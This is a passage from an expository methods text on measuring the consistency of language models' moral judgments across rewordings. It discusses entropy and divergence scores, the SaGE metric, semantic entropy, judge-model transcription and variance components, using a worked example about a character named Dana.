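Summing over rephrasings helps find a model's overall leaning, but it removes the differences between wordings that a consistency test needs. The inconsistency in the paper's title came from changing the number of actions in each question. The researchers asked about each of six actions alone, then in every pair, in every group of three, and all together, for 42 questions per dilemma. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that reflected sanctity when it had alternatives, but endorsed it comparatively often when asked about it alone. These answers may be consistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best option.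 Llama-3-70b often chose the action that reflected authority from several options, but rejected it when asked about it alone. This is harder to defend, unless the model treated the alternatives as even worse.

*TrolleyBench* measures entropy across a conversation, asking yes-or-no questions about a dilemma and adding clarifying and contradictory follow-ups. It combines an entropy-based Inconsistency Score with an Ethical Consistency Index for contradictions. The design needs both because a model may reasonably change its answer from "yes" to "no" when a follow-up adds a relevant fact, and entropy would rise just as it would if the model had contradicted itself. The four models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini, reached only middling consistency.

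### When two scores rank models in opposite orders

In 2026, Liang introduced Moral Consistency Variance (MCV) in a pilot with 50 synthetic dilemmas. MCV is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's verdicts under a baseline prompt and its verdicts under five variants. The variants changed the text around the dilemma but not the story or the two options. Liang checked 20 pairs of prompts and found the facts and options unchanged in all of them.

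| Model | MCV | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0.0014 | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0.0022 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.0059 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0227 | 1.2% |

Gemini appears almost four times as unstable as SmolLM2, a very small open model, when measured by MCV. But SmolLM2's verdicts flipped in about 73 of 250 comparisons, while Gemini's flipped in three.

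Both results can be right. Suppose a variant lowers SmolLM2's probability of one verdict from 0.52 to 0.47. The more likely verdict changes, which counts as a flip, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.005 with natural logarithms. If Gemini's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the verdict doesn't flip, yet the divergence is 0.025. These hypothetical shifts are nearly the same size, and together they reproduce the pattern in the table. Jensen-Shannon divergence would produce the same pattern, since its value is about six times as large for the shift near certainty.

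If this explanation is right, SmolLM2 was close to undecided on many of the dilemmas. Its high flip rate would matter little to a user, who would get roughly a coin toss under any prompt. Gemini's shifts would be more noticeable in relative terms, because an answer could go from appearing once in a hundred tries to appearing five times.

But a few large reversals could also have produced Gemini's average. A change from 0.95 to 0.05 has a divergence of 2.65, and two such changes would account for most of Gemini's total over 250 comparisons. The average doesn't distinguish a couple of complete reversals from many tiny shifts, though they would matter very differently to users. Liang concludes that MCV can reveal instability that agreement between verdicts would miss. That seems right, but a model can also have a low MCV because it has hardly any preference to change, as SmolLM2 does.

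### Estimating entropy from a few answers

Researchers have to estimate these scores from a limited number of answers, and the errors don't simply average out. Estimated entropy tends to be too low, because small samples often miss the rarer verdict. The true entropy for wording B is 0.722 bits. With only five answers, there is a 33 percent chance that all of them are "wrong", which gives an estimate of zero. The estimate averages 0.549 bits with five answers and 0.639 with ten. For larger samples of $N$ answers, the shortfall is roughly

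$$\frac{K-1}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

Estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence tends to be too high. Entropy is underestimated more for each wording than for the pool, which contains more answers, so the gap between pooled and average entropy widens. If a model's probability of "wrong" were 0.8 under all six forms in MoralChoice, the true divergence would be zero, but the estimate would average about 0.15 bits with five answers per form and 0.07 with ten.

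This upward bias is too small to push a model past Scherrer and colleagues' limit of 0.4, so it can't explain the inconsistency they found in the small OpenAI models. But it complicates comparisons between their clear and ambiguous dilemmas, which had different numbers of answers. A score based on the most divergent pair is biased further upward, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large.

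More answers reduce both errors. With 300 answers per text, as in the insider-trading experiment by Libert and colleagues, the shortfall in entropy is about 0.002 bits for two possible outcomes. A researcher who can't collect that many can measure the bias the same way as for flip rates, by calculating the divergence between groups of answers to identical text.

Kullback-Leibler divergence also has a problem with zero counts. Suppose all ten answers to the baseline are "wrong", and one of ten answers to a rewording is "not wrong". The divergence from the rewording to the baseline is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the result depends heavily on the constant. Adding 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.09 bits, while adding 0.01 gives 0.53. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.05 bits without any adjustment, and is always finite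 because the pool includes every verdict that any wording produced. Zero counts are most common for models that are nearly certain, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is also most sensitive to small changes for those models.

### Choosing a score

Like flip rates, entropy and divergence are zero for a model that answers "wrong" to everything, so a test still needs dilemmas that should receive different verdicts. For a single dilemma, the average entropy within wordings and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between wordings add up to the pooled entropy, so a study that reports those two and a flip rate covers most of what a reader wants to know.

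| Question | Score | Value for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| How often does rewording change the most common verdict? | Flip rate of modal verdicts | 33.3%, compared with A |
| How often do two answers to the same text disagree? | Noise floor | 31% |
| How much does the verdict depend on which dilemma the model is judging? | Kappa or alpha | Needs more dilemmas |
| How uncertain is the verdict if we don't know the wording? | Pooled entropy | 0.881 bits |
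| How uncertain is it if we do? | Average entropy within wordings | 0.699 bits |
| How much does the distribution of verdicts depend on the wording? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.183 bits |
| How different are the two wordings that are furthest apart? | Largest pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.296 bits |
| How far do other wordings move the verdicts from a chosen baseline? | Average Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.417 bits, from A |

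## Scoring free-form moral answers

Flip rates, kappa and entropy all count verdicts from a short list. But people who ask an AI model for advice usually get prose, in which the model may sympathize, discuss both sides and suggest what to do next without calling anyone wrong. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent models a Reddit dilemma with no instructions, the models tended to offer support and practical advice. A researcher can't count flips between such answers until someone decides which ones express the same judgment. In the formula for the probability of a verdict, this means deciding which texts belong in $c(v)$, the set of answers that amount to verdict $v$.

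Comparing the words in two free-form answers isn't enough to tell whether they make the same moral judgment. "Dana should have told her" and "Staying silent was a betrayal" have no words in common but condemn the same act, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its verdict. Researchers have tried averaging the similarity between answers, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and using a second model to turn each answer into a verdict.

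### SaGE and rules of thumb

The simplest score is the average similarity over all pairs of answers. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to $n$ wordings, it is

$$\bar s = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(a_i, a_j)$$

BLEU and ROUGE measure how similar two texts are by counting the words and phrases the texts share. BERTScore compares embeddings of the texts' tokens, so it can also match synonyms.

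Bonagiri and colleagues wanted to compare the moral principles behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. Their score, SaGE, is short for Semantic Graph Entropy, and calculating it takes five steps:

1. Vicuna writes five paraphrases of a moral question, and ParaScore filters out the poor ones.
2. The tested model answers each paraphrase once.
3. A language model writes a "rule of thumb" for each answer, which is a short general statement about right and wrong behavior.
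4. A program computes an embedding of each rule.
5. A formula based on entropy combines the cosine similarities between the embeddings into one score.

Bonagiri and colleagues define a rule of thumb as a principle that a model has inferred from its training data and uses in its judgments. But Vicuna wrote the rules, so they are its interpretation of another model's answers. In one example in the prompt for this step, the question is "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" and the answer is that it never is. The example's rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", although the answer didn't mention cowardice. If Vicuna adds ideas like this to the rules for some answers and not others, the tested model looks less consistent than it is. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that this step can itself introduce inconsistencies.

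SaGE uses one answer per paraphrase, so a low score can come from the rewording or from randomness in the answers. Bonagiri and colleagues measured this randomness only in an experiment on sampling temperature.

Some differences between answers are also legitimate. *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a master's thesis (Bonagiri, 2025), gives "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?" and "Is it right to inform a friend that their romantic partner is cheating?" as an example of equivalent questions. But a model could answer "it depends" to the first and "yes" to the second without contradicting itself, because they differ in much the same way as "Should he have done this?" and "Was this wrong?"

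### Comparing SaGE with human readers

To validate the SaGE score, Bonagiri and colleagues selected 500 data points with questions that call for a moral opinion. Three people read pairs of answers and marked whether the two meant the same thing. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868). The researchers then correlated these human ratings with SaGE and with three simpler scores.

| Text scored | SaGE | BERTScore | ROUGE | BLEU |
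|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.391 |
| Rules | 0.592 | 0.527 | 0.476 | 0.412 |

SaGE did best, but its lead over BERTScore is small. With 500 independent data points, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.62, which includes BERTScore's 0.522. Even when applied to rules, SaGE accounts for only about 35 percent of the variation in the human ratings ($0.592^2$). It might be good enough to compare averages over thousands of questions, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model was consistent on any one question.

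It is also unclear what SaGE was correlated with. The paper's text describes the entropy of the yes-or-no ratings for each question, but the caption of the results table refers to their average. If readers say that every pair of answers matches, or that no pair does, the entropy is zero, while the average is at opposite ends of its range in the two cases.

*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, reports the same four correlations, to three decimal places, for answers but higher ones for rules (0.696 for SaGE and 0.618 for BERTScore). It also describes a different human study, with 1,000 randomly selected questions and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68. Two different samples are unlikely to produce four identical correlations, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

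### The published scores

The results for the 11 models that Bonagiri and colleagues tested are now mainly of historical interest. The table includes only two of the five OPT models, and the other three scored between them.

| Model | SaGE of answers | SaGE of rules |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| OPT-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
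| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |

The paper stresses that no model scored above 0.681, but 1 is not a realistic target. In the early version, the paraphrased questions scored only 0.860 when compared with one another, even though Vicuna had written them to mean the same thing. Some of the gap between 0.681 and 1 therefore comes from ordinary differences in wording, which a consistent model would also produce.

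GPT-4 ranks second when SaGE is applied to answers and fifth when it is applied to rules. The scores based on rules matched the human ratings better, but the figure of 0.681 comes from the answers.

The two papers also differ on which GPT model was more consistent. The later one gives GPT-3.5 a score of 0.681 and GPT-4 a score of 0.641, and notes that the older model scored higher. The early version reverses these scores and calls GPT-4 the most consistent. The two models' BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results are also swapped, so one of the papers probably mislabeled the models.

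In another experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues added a human-written rule of thumb to each question and told GPT-3.5 to keep it in mind. Its score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. They conclude that models can be taught to follow rules consistently. But if all the paraphrases of a question came with the same rule, the model could raise its score just by repeating that rule in every answer.

### What SaGE's formula measures

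Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between rules $i$ and $j$. SaGE gives each rule a weight according to its total similarity to all the rules, including itself, and takes the entropy of the weights:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

These weights add up to one, but they aren't the probabilities of different verdicts, so $H$ doesn't behave like the entropy of verdicts. If the rules are all identical, or all equally unlike one another, they have equal weights and $H$ reaches its maximum of $\log n$. So $H$ alone can't distinguish perfect consistency from complete inconsistency.

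Suppose four of five answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The first four each have a weight of 0.22, and the outlier has 0.12. Dividing $H$ by its maximum gives 0.986. If the four were identical and the outlier had a similarity of zero to them, the result would still be 0.950.

Since $H$ barely changes, the score depends almost entirely on the number that multiplies it, which differs between the two papers. The early version multiplies $H$ by the average distance between the answers, where distance is one minus similarity, and also bases the weights on distance. The later paper multiplies $H$ by the average similarity instead, adds a division by $\log n$, and leaves out the minus sign in the definition of entropy. Bonagiri's thesis reprints this later formula unchanged. The table shows what different versions give for the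 example.

| Formula | Five identical answers | Four similar answers and an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 | 0.49 |
| Later paper, as printed | 2 | 1.65 |
| Later paper, with the minus sign restored | 0 | 0.35 |
| Later paper, with the minus sign and average distance | 1 | 0.665 |

These figures use natural logarithms, and the averages exclude each answer's similarity to itself. When the answers are identical, the weights in the early version are undefined (0/0), but the average distance is zero, so the natural score is 1.

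The formula printed in the later paper can't have produced the published scores, which are all below 1, because it gives more than 1 whenever the average similarity is positive. Restoring the minus sign isn't enough, because identical answers would then score 0 even though a higher score is supposed to mean more consistency. Replacing average similarity with average distance fixes this.

The early version's score rises with consistency, as it should, but it also depends on the number of answers. If all the answers have a similarity of 0.66 to one another, a set of five scores 0.45 and a set of ten scores 0.22. Yet the two papers report the same pair of scores for the GPT models, although the early version describes ten paraphrases per question and the later one five. Anyone comparing a new model with the published results should run the released code, because the printed formulas don't make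 clear how the scores were calculated.

With the corrected formula, the example scores 0.665. The average similarity is 0.66, so entropy adds only 0.005. SaGE is therefore nearly the same as the average similarity between embeddings, and its small lead over BERTScore probably comes from a better choice of embedding model. Bonagiri and colleagues also used SaGE to study temperature and accuracy, and those results are best understood as findings about average similarity.

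An average can also hide whether a model's answers differ somewhat every time or are nearly always the same with an occasional exception, which is the pattern that matters most to a user. Five answers that all have a similarity of 0.66 to one another get almost the same score as four near-copies and one entirely different answer. Embeddings may also miss a reversal, just as they can miss a small but important change in a paraphrase. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, warn that cosine distance can place contradictory claims close together.

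### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those that mean the same thing. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. They designed it for factual questions, where answers with many different meanings can be a sign that a model is making things up.

A program takes the answers one at a time and uses an entailment classifier to compare each with one member of every existing group. The new answer joins a group if the two texts entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. Researchers with access to token probabilities can calculate these shares from the answers' probabilities instead of counting answers.

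If the four similar answers in the example mean the same thing and the outlier means something else, the answers form two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits, or 0.31 after dividing by the maximum for five answers. Five answers with five different meanings would score 1. Unlike average similarity, semantic entropy can distinguish a model that occasionally gives a different answer from one that never gives the same answer twice.

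The classifier also needs the question as input, because "yes" means opposite things in reply to "Was this wrong?" and "Was this acceptable?" To separate the effect of wording from random variation, a researcher should pool the answers to all the wordings before grouping them. Each wording then has a distribution over the same groups, and the researcher can calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these distributions.

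### Why moral answers are hard to group

Requiring entailment in both directions works well for short factual answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Moral answers are harder to match because they often include reasons and qualifications. Here are five invented answers about Dana, who didn't tell her friend about the affair.

| Answer | Group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It was wrong of Dana not to tell her friend. | 1 | Wrong |
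| Dana was wrong not to tell her friend. | 1 | Wrong |
| Dana was wrong not to tell her friend, because friends owe each other honesty. | 2 | Wrong |
| Dana was wrong not to tell her friend, whose health could be at risk. | 3 | Wrong |
| It depends how close they are, but telling her would usually be kinder. | 4 | Unclear |

The third answer entails the first, but the first doesn't entail the third because it doesn't mention honesty, so a strict classifier would put them in different groups. The semantic entropy of the five answers is 1.92 bits, not far below the maximum of 2.32, although four of them give the same verdict and none defends Dana. If we looked only at verdicts, the entropy would be 0.72 bits with "unclear" counted as a separate verdict, or zero if we read the last answer as a mild "wrong".

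A less strict measure could reduce this problem. Shukla and colleagues propose one for checking mathematical reasoning, though they had not yet reported results. They define the distance between two claims as one minus the average of the probabilities that each claim entails the other. The first and third answers about Dana, which differ by an added reason, would be about 0.5 apart. But "Dana was wrong, unless her friend already knew" would also be about 0.5 from the first answer, even though the added exception could change the verdict in the case at hand.

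Whether different reasons should count as inconsistency depends on what the researcher wants to know. Bonagiri and colleagues define moral consistency as following equivalent rules in similar scenarios, so by their definition a model that keeps its verdict but changes its reason is inconsistent. That seems too strict if the reasons are compatible. Someone can believe that Dana owed her friend honesty and also worry about the friend's health, but mention only one of these when asked. Still, different reasons can lead to different verdicts in other cases. Keeping quiet about an affair that ended years ago and posed no health risk might be fine if only the risk to health made Dana's silence wrong, but not if friends always owe each other honesty.

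Scoring verdicts and reasons separately is therefore useful, but reasons are difficult to classify even when they are one sentence long. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios, five times each, and justify every rating in one sentence. They used software to label each justification with one of six moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty or sanctity. Two methods based on word lists matched the intended concern 56.0 and 56.7 percent of the time, and a combined method matched it 88.1 percent of the time.

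The 88.1 percent is misleading, however, because the combined method was correct by construction on 1,903 of the 2,700 justifications. The researchers treated these as "easy" because a word list had already given them the intended label, and they kept those labels. To reach 88.1 percent overall, the method must have been right on about 60 percent of the other 797. Someone using it on new text wouldn't know the intended label and couldn't pick out the easy cases this way. The intended label also belongs to the scenario, so if a model gave a sensible reason of a different kind, labeling that reason correctly would count as an error.

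### Having a second model record the verdict

If only the verdict matters, a second model can read each answer and record its verdict as "wrong", "not wrong" or "no clear verdict". This *transcription* lets researchers apply flip rates, kappa and verdict entropy to free-form answers. Its reliability depends on how clearly the original answers state a judgment.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports almost perfect agreement between judge models scoring free-form answers. The study presented well-known dilemmas with two courses of action and had models state their decision in their own words. Judge models from two families then recorded which course each answer had chosen, or that it hadn't clearly committed to either. Of 23,035 answers, 97.5 percent received a definite verdict from both judges. The judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored, with a kappa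 of 0.985. In the 22,471 cases where both recorded a definite choice, they always recorded the same one, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer had committed at all.

The judges' verdicts also stayed the same when the question was presented to them differently. Swapping the order of the two courses changed none of 2,257 definite verdicts, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123.

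Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, so the study's author also labeled 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels. When the author and a judge both found a definite choice in an answer, they agreed on what it was in all 91 cases for one judge and in 98.8 percent of cases for the other. They agreed less often on whether an answer contained a definite choice, in 87.9 percent of cases for one judge and 78.3 percent for the other (kappas of 0.80 and 0.66). The cases were selected for being hard, so these percentages don't apply to typical answers, and one person's labels can't show how much people would disagree with one another.

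Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found unstructured replies to the Reddit dilemmas much harder to score. Two people sorted a sample of the replies, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.57 when they chose among five verdicts and 0.76 when they chose between two. Most of their disagreements were about whether a reply blamed only the narrator or everyone, and whether it blamed no one or gave no verdict.

GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the full set of replies, agreed with the two human readers less than they agreed with each other. On the 59 validation replies left after removing duplicates, its kappas with the readers were 0.356 and 0.465, while the readers' kappa with each other was 0.588. It labeled 40 percent of the replies "no verdict", compared with 15 to 19 percent for the readers, probably because it treated hedged advice as declining to judge. Its agreement was much higher on whether the narrator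 was to blame, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.90.

The 55 percent flip rate for unstructured prompts may therefore be too high, since every reply recorded as "no verdict" counts as a flip. If people had sorted those replies, some would probably have received the same verdict as before. We can't use the validation sample to estimate how many, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva deliberately included extra ambiguous replies in it.

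The 99.3 percent agreement and the kappa of 0.57 come from tasks of different difficulty, so the gap between them doesn't show that models read moral advice better than people. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* had its models choose between two courses, so the judges only had to recognize the choice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models only the story, so the readers had to infer who was to blame from replies that often didn't say. With only two categories to choose from, the readers reached a kappa of 0.76, similar to the author's kappas with the judges on the hard cases in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*.

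Deciding what an answer says should also be easier than deciding what is right. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 everyday dilemmas and recorded which action was preferable. Even with descriptions of the consequences, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.32 for one set of these judgments and 0.36 for the other. It was 0.92 when they recorded what would be best for a particular person in the story. A model that transcribes verdicts therefore needs clear instructions to record the judgment in the answer rather than make its own. If it makes its own judgment when an answer is vague, the study could measure the transcribing model's consistency instead of the tested model's.

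### How transcription errors affect consistency scores

Random transcription errors make a model look less consistent. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the transcriber records the wrong one with probability $e$, and two answers truly disagree with probability $d$. If the errors are independent, the observed rate of disagreement is

$$2e(1-e) + (1-2e)^2\,d$$

If the transcriber has an error rate of 5 percent, a model that never changes its verdict appears to disagree with itself 9.5 percent of the time, and a true disagreement rate of 10 percent appears as 17.6 percent. With an error rate of 1 percent, the same true rate appears as 11.6 percent. The high agreement in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* is therefore valuable, because even a fairly accurate transcriber can add as much disagreement as the effects that many studies are designed to measure.

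Random errors also raise the noise floor, so comparing the model's answers when the text is identical helps correct for them. Systematic errors are harder to detect. Suppose one wording of a dilemma leads to blunt answers and another to polite ones, and the transcriber often records polite criticism as "no clear verdict". The model would seem to change its verdict when it had only changed its tone. Transcribing the answers again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the transcriber would probably repeat the mistake.

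The transcription instructions should also be the same for every wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompt for the original Reddit posts included five worked examples, one of which showed that sympathetic criticism still counts as blaming the narrator. Their prompts for the first-person and third-person versions of the stories had no examples. Some of the apparent differences between these versions under unstructured prompts could therefore come from the transcriber.

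To check for such errors, people can read a random sample of answers from each wording without knowing which wording produced them. They can also read a separate sample of hedged answers to check how reliably the transcriber recognizes whether an answer contains a verdict, which is where most disagreements occurred in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*. Researchers should also report the share of answers with no clear verdict for each wording. If a model condemns Dana under one wording and declines to judge under another, dropping the unclear answers would make it look perfectly consistent.

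## Dividing variation between sampling and wording

Jensen-Shannon divergence splits our uncertainty about a verdict into a part that remains when we know the wording and a part that comes from not knowing it. Variance splits the same way, and researchers can divide it further, so one analysis can compare the effects of dilemmas, wordings, repeated answers and anything else they varied. The part of the total variance that comes from one source is called a *variance component*.

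### The split for one dilemma

If "wrong" counts as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, a single verdict from a model that answers "wrong" with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

Suppose a researcher picks one of $n$ wordings at random and asks once. The probability of "wrong" is then the average $\bar p$, so the variance is $\bar p - \bar p^2$. Adding and subtracting the average of the squared probabilities $p_w^2$ turns this into

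$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{wording}}$$

This is the law of total variance for a yes-or-no verdict. The first part is the variance within each wording, averaged over all wordings, and the second is the variance in the probability of a "yes" from one wording to another.

| Wording | Probability of "wrong" | Sampling variance | Squared distance from 0.7 |
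|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.155 | 0.055 |

For Dana, sampling contributes 0.155 of the total variance of 0.210, and wording contributes the other 0.055, or 26 percent. Nearly three quarters of the wording variance comes from C. If there are more than two possible verdicts, a researcher can do the same calculation for each verdict and add up the results.

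If a model gives a particular answer to a text with probability $p$, two answers to that text disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is twice the sampling variance, $p(1-p)$, so the sampling part is half the noise floor of 31 percent. Wording's share is somewhat smaller, 21 percent, when variation is measured by entropy, which weights changes differently.

The figure of 0.055 describes only these four wordings. If they are a sample of the many ways to ask about Dana, the usual estimate divides the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four. The wording component is then 0.073, and its share is 32 percent.

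The share due to wording also depends on the temperature, so a figure such as one quarter means little unless the temperature is reported too. With greedy decoding and one-word answers, Dana's verdicts would differ only between wordings, so wording would account for all of the variance, even though the model is the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, saw a similar shift when comparing models on a coding test. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from random variation in the answers, and at 0.2 most came from differences between questions, while the total stayed about the same.

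### Many dilemmas

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this split to many sources at once. Its users traditionally applied it to exams, where a grade depends on the student but also on the task and the examiner. For moral verdicts, suppose a researcher puts every dilemma $d$ into the same set of templates $w$, some with the question before the story and some with it after, and asks $r$ times. Each verdict is then a sum of effects:

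$$Y_{dwr} = \mu + D_d + W_w + (DW)_{dw} + E_{dwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $D$ is how much more or less often the model condemns this dilemma than others, $W$ is a shift that a template causes in every dilemma, and $DW$ is the shift it causes in this dilemma in particular. $E$ is what changes when the researcher repeats the same text. If the effects are independent, their variances add:

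$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_D + \sigma^2_W + \sigma^2_{DW} + \sigma^2_E$$

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference between $W$ and $DW$. Both judge Dana and Marcus, who broke a promise to his brother.

| | Model 1, template 1 | Model 1, template 2 | Model 2, template 1 | Model 2, template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "wrong" for Dana | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of "wrong" for Marcus | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
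| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both models have a total variance of 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the dilemma and 0.19 from sampling. The remaining 0.01 is all $W$ in Model 1 and all $DW$ in Model 2. In Model 1, the second template makes the model more lenient towards everyone by the same amount, so a researcher can measure that shift and subtract it. In Model 2, the second template makes the model more lenient towards Dana and harsher towards Marcus, so no single adjustment would help. Because Model 2's average rate of condemnation is 60 percent under both templates, a researcher who compared only averages would conclude that wording had no effect.

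The interaction $DW$ therefore matters most for consistency. It measures how much the wording changes which acts the model condemns, rather than how severely the model judges in general. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's unstructured prompts seem to have caused a large general shift, since the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. But both effects can change the verdict someone gets on a single dilemma, so a measure of how often that verdict would change should include $\sigma^2_W + \sigma^2_{DW}$.

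For most paraphrase sets, we can't separate $W$ from $DW$, because wording C of one dilemma has nothing in common with wording C of another. For example, "stays out of it" belongs to Dana's story and has no counterpart in Marcus's. The analysis then has a single component for wordings within dilemmas, which combines $W$ and $DW$.

The components also depend on the scale of measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, splits the variation in both probabilities and log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A template that adds 1 to the log-odds of every dilemma moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. On the probability scale, this uniform shift appears partly as an interaction between template and dilemma. It is worth checking whether a small interaction remains in a model fitted to log-odds.

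Separating the interaction between dilemma and template from sampling variation requires at least two answers to the same text. The Stanford chapter explains that with one answer per combination, an unusual verdict could be a consistent response to that wording or chance, and no statistical method can distinguish the two. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has one score for each combination of 1,000 complaints, 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six orders of the options, so its highest-order interaction cannot be separated from the residual. The lower-order components are still informative. Differences between the two AI models that wrote the paraphrases accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in scores for the same complaint. Paraphrases in the voices of different personas led to decisions only 1.1 percent further apart than paraphrases in the same voice. With only two rewriting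 models, the 47.1 percent figure is a poor estimate of how much other models would differ, but it is a good reason to use more than one.

### Why small samples exaggerate the effect of wording

Squaring the difference between two estimated probabilities exaggerates the effect of wording, as it did for wordings B and D with two samples of each. Suppose a researcher collects $n$ answers to each of two wordings, and $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the shares that say "wrong". The expected value of a squared quantity is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so

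$$E\left[(\bar X - \bar Y)^2\right] = (p_X - p_Y)^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

On average, the squared difference between the two sample averages exceeds the true squared difference by the last term. With five answers per wording, it averages 0.06 for wordings A and B, where the true value is 0.01, and 0.42 for A and C, where the true value is 0.36. The relative error is largest where wording matters least, so it can make a steady model look sensitive to wording.

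Oesterheld corrects for this in the experiment on rewritten critiques by subtracting an estimate of the extra term:

$$(\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}{n}, \qquad s_X^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - \bar X)^2$$

Suppose a model answers "wrong" all five times under wording A and three out of five times under wording B. The naive estimate is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The answers to A don't vary, and the estimated variance for B is 0.30, so the correction subtracts $0.30/5 = 0.06$ and leaves 0.10. If four of five answers were "wrong" under both wordings, the naive estimate would be zero and the corrected one −0.08.

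A squared difference can't be negative, but its estimate must sometimes fall below zero to be right on average. Researchers should keep the negative values when they average over dilemmas, because replacing each one with zero would bring back the exaggeration. Absolute differences would be easier to interpret, but Oesterheld uses squared differences because there is probably no unbiased estimator for the absolute difference.

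Adding more dilemmas doesn't remove the error, because every dilemma's estimate is too high by a similar amount and the average converges on the wrong value. Wang tested the equivalent correction on pairs of models that answered 500 mathematics problems five times each. Without the correction, there was a typical error of about 70 percent in the estimate of how much the gap between two models varied from problem to problem, even with a resampled set of 2,000 problems.

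The extreme case is collecting only one answer per wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this the "sampling fallacy" because an analysis that leaves out random variation attributes it to the prompt. If a researcher asked about Dana once in each of the four wordings and took the variance of the four verdicts as the effect of wording, the result would average 0.228, about three times the correct estimate of 0.073, and the researcher could not detect the error from those four answers.

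Oesterheld collected 20 to 40 responses per text, with more for the noisier models. The score divides by the model's overall variance, which stops a model from doing well by rating everything alike. This mattered because some of the randomly generated prompts contained only examples with low ratings. With two versions of each text, the average squared difference is twice the variance component for wordings within items, so the score is closely related to the share of variance that comes from wording. If the denominator is the variance of single answers, a model could improve its score by answering more randomly, so anyone who adapts the score should check what the denominator includes.

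### Using a pilot to plan a study

Once a small pilot study has estimated the components, a researcher can predict the precision of any larger design. If a study uses $n_D$ dilemmas, $n_W$ templates and $n_R$ repeats, the variance of the model's overall rate of "wrong" verdicts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_D}{n_D} + \frac{\sigma^2_W}{n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{DW}}{n_D n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{n_D n_W n_R}$$

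To estimate the model's leaning on one particular dilemma, only that dilemma's answers help, and the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_W + \sigma^2_{DW}}{n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{n_W n_R}$$

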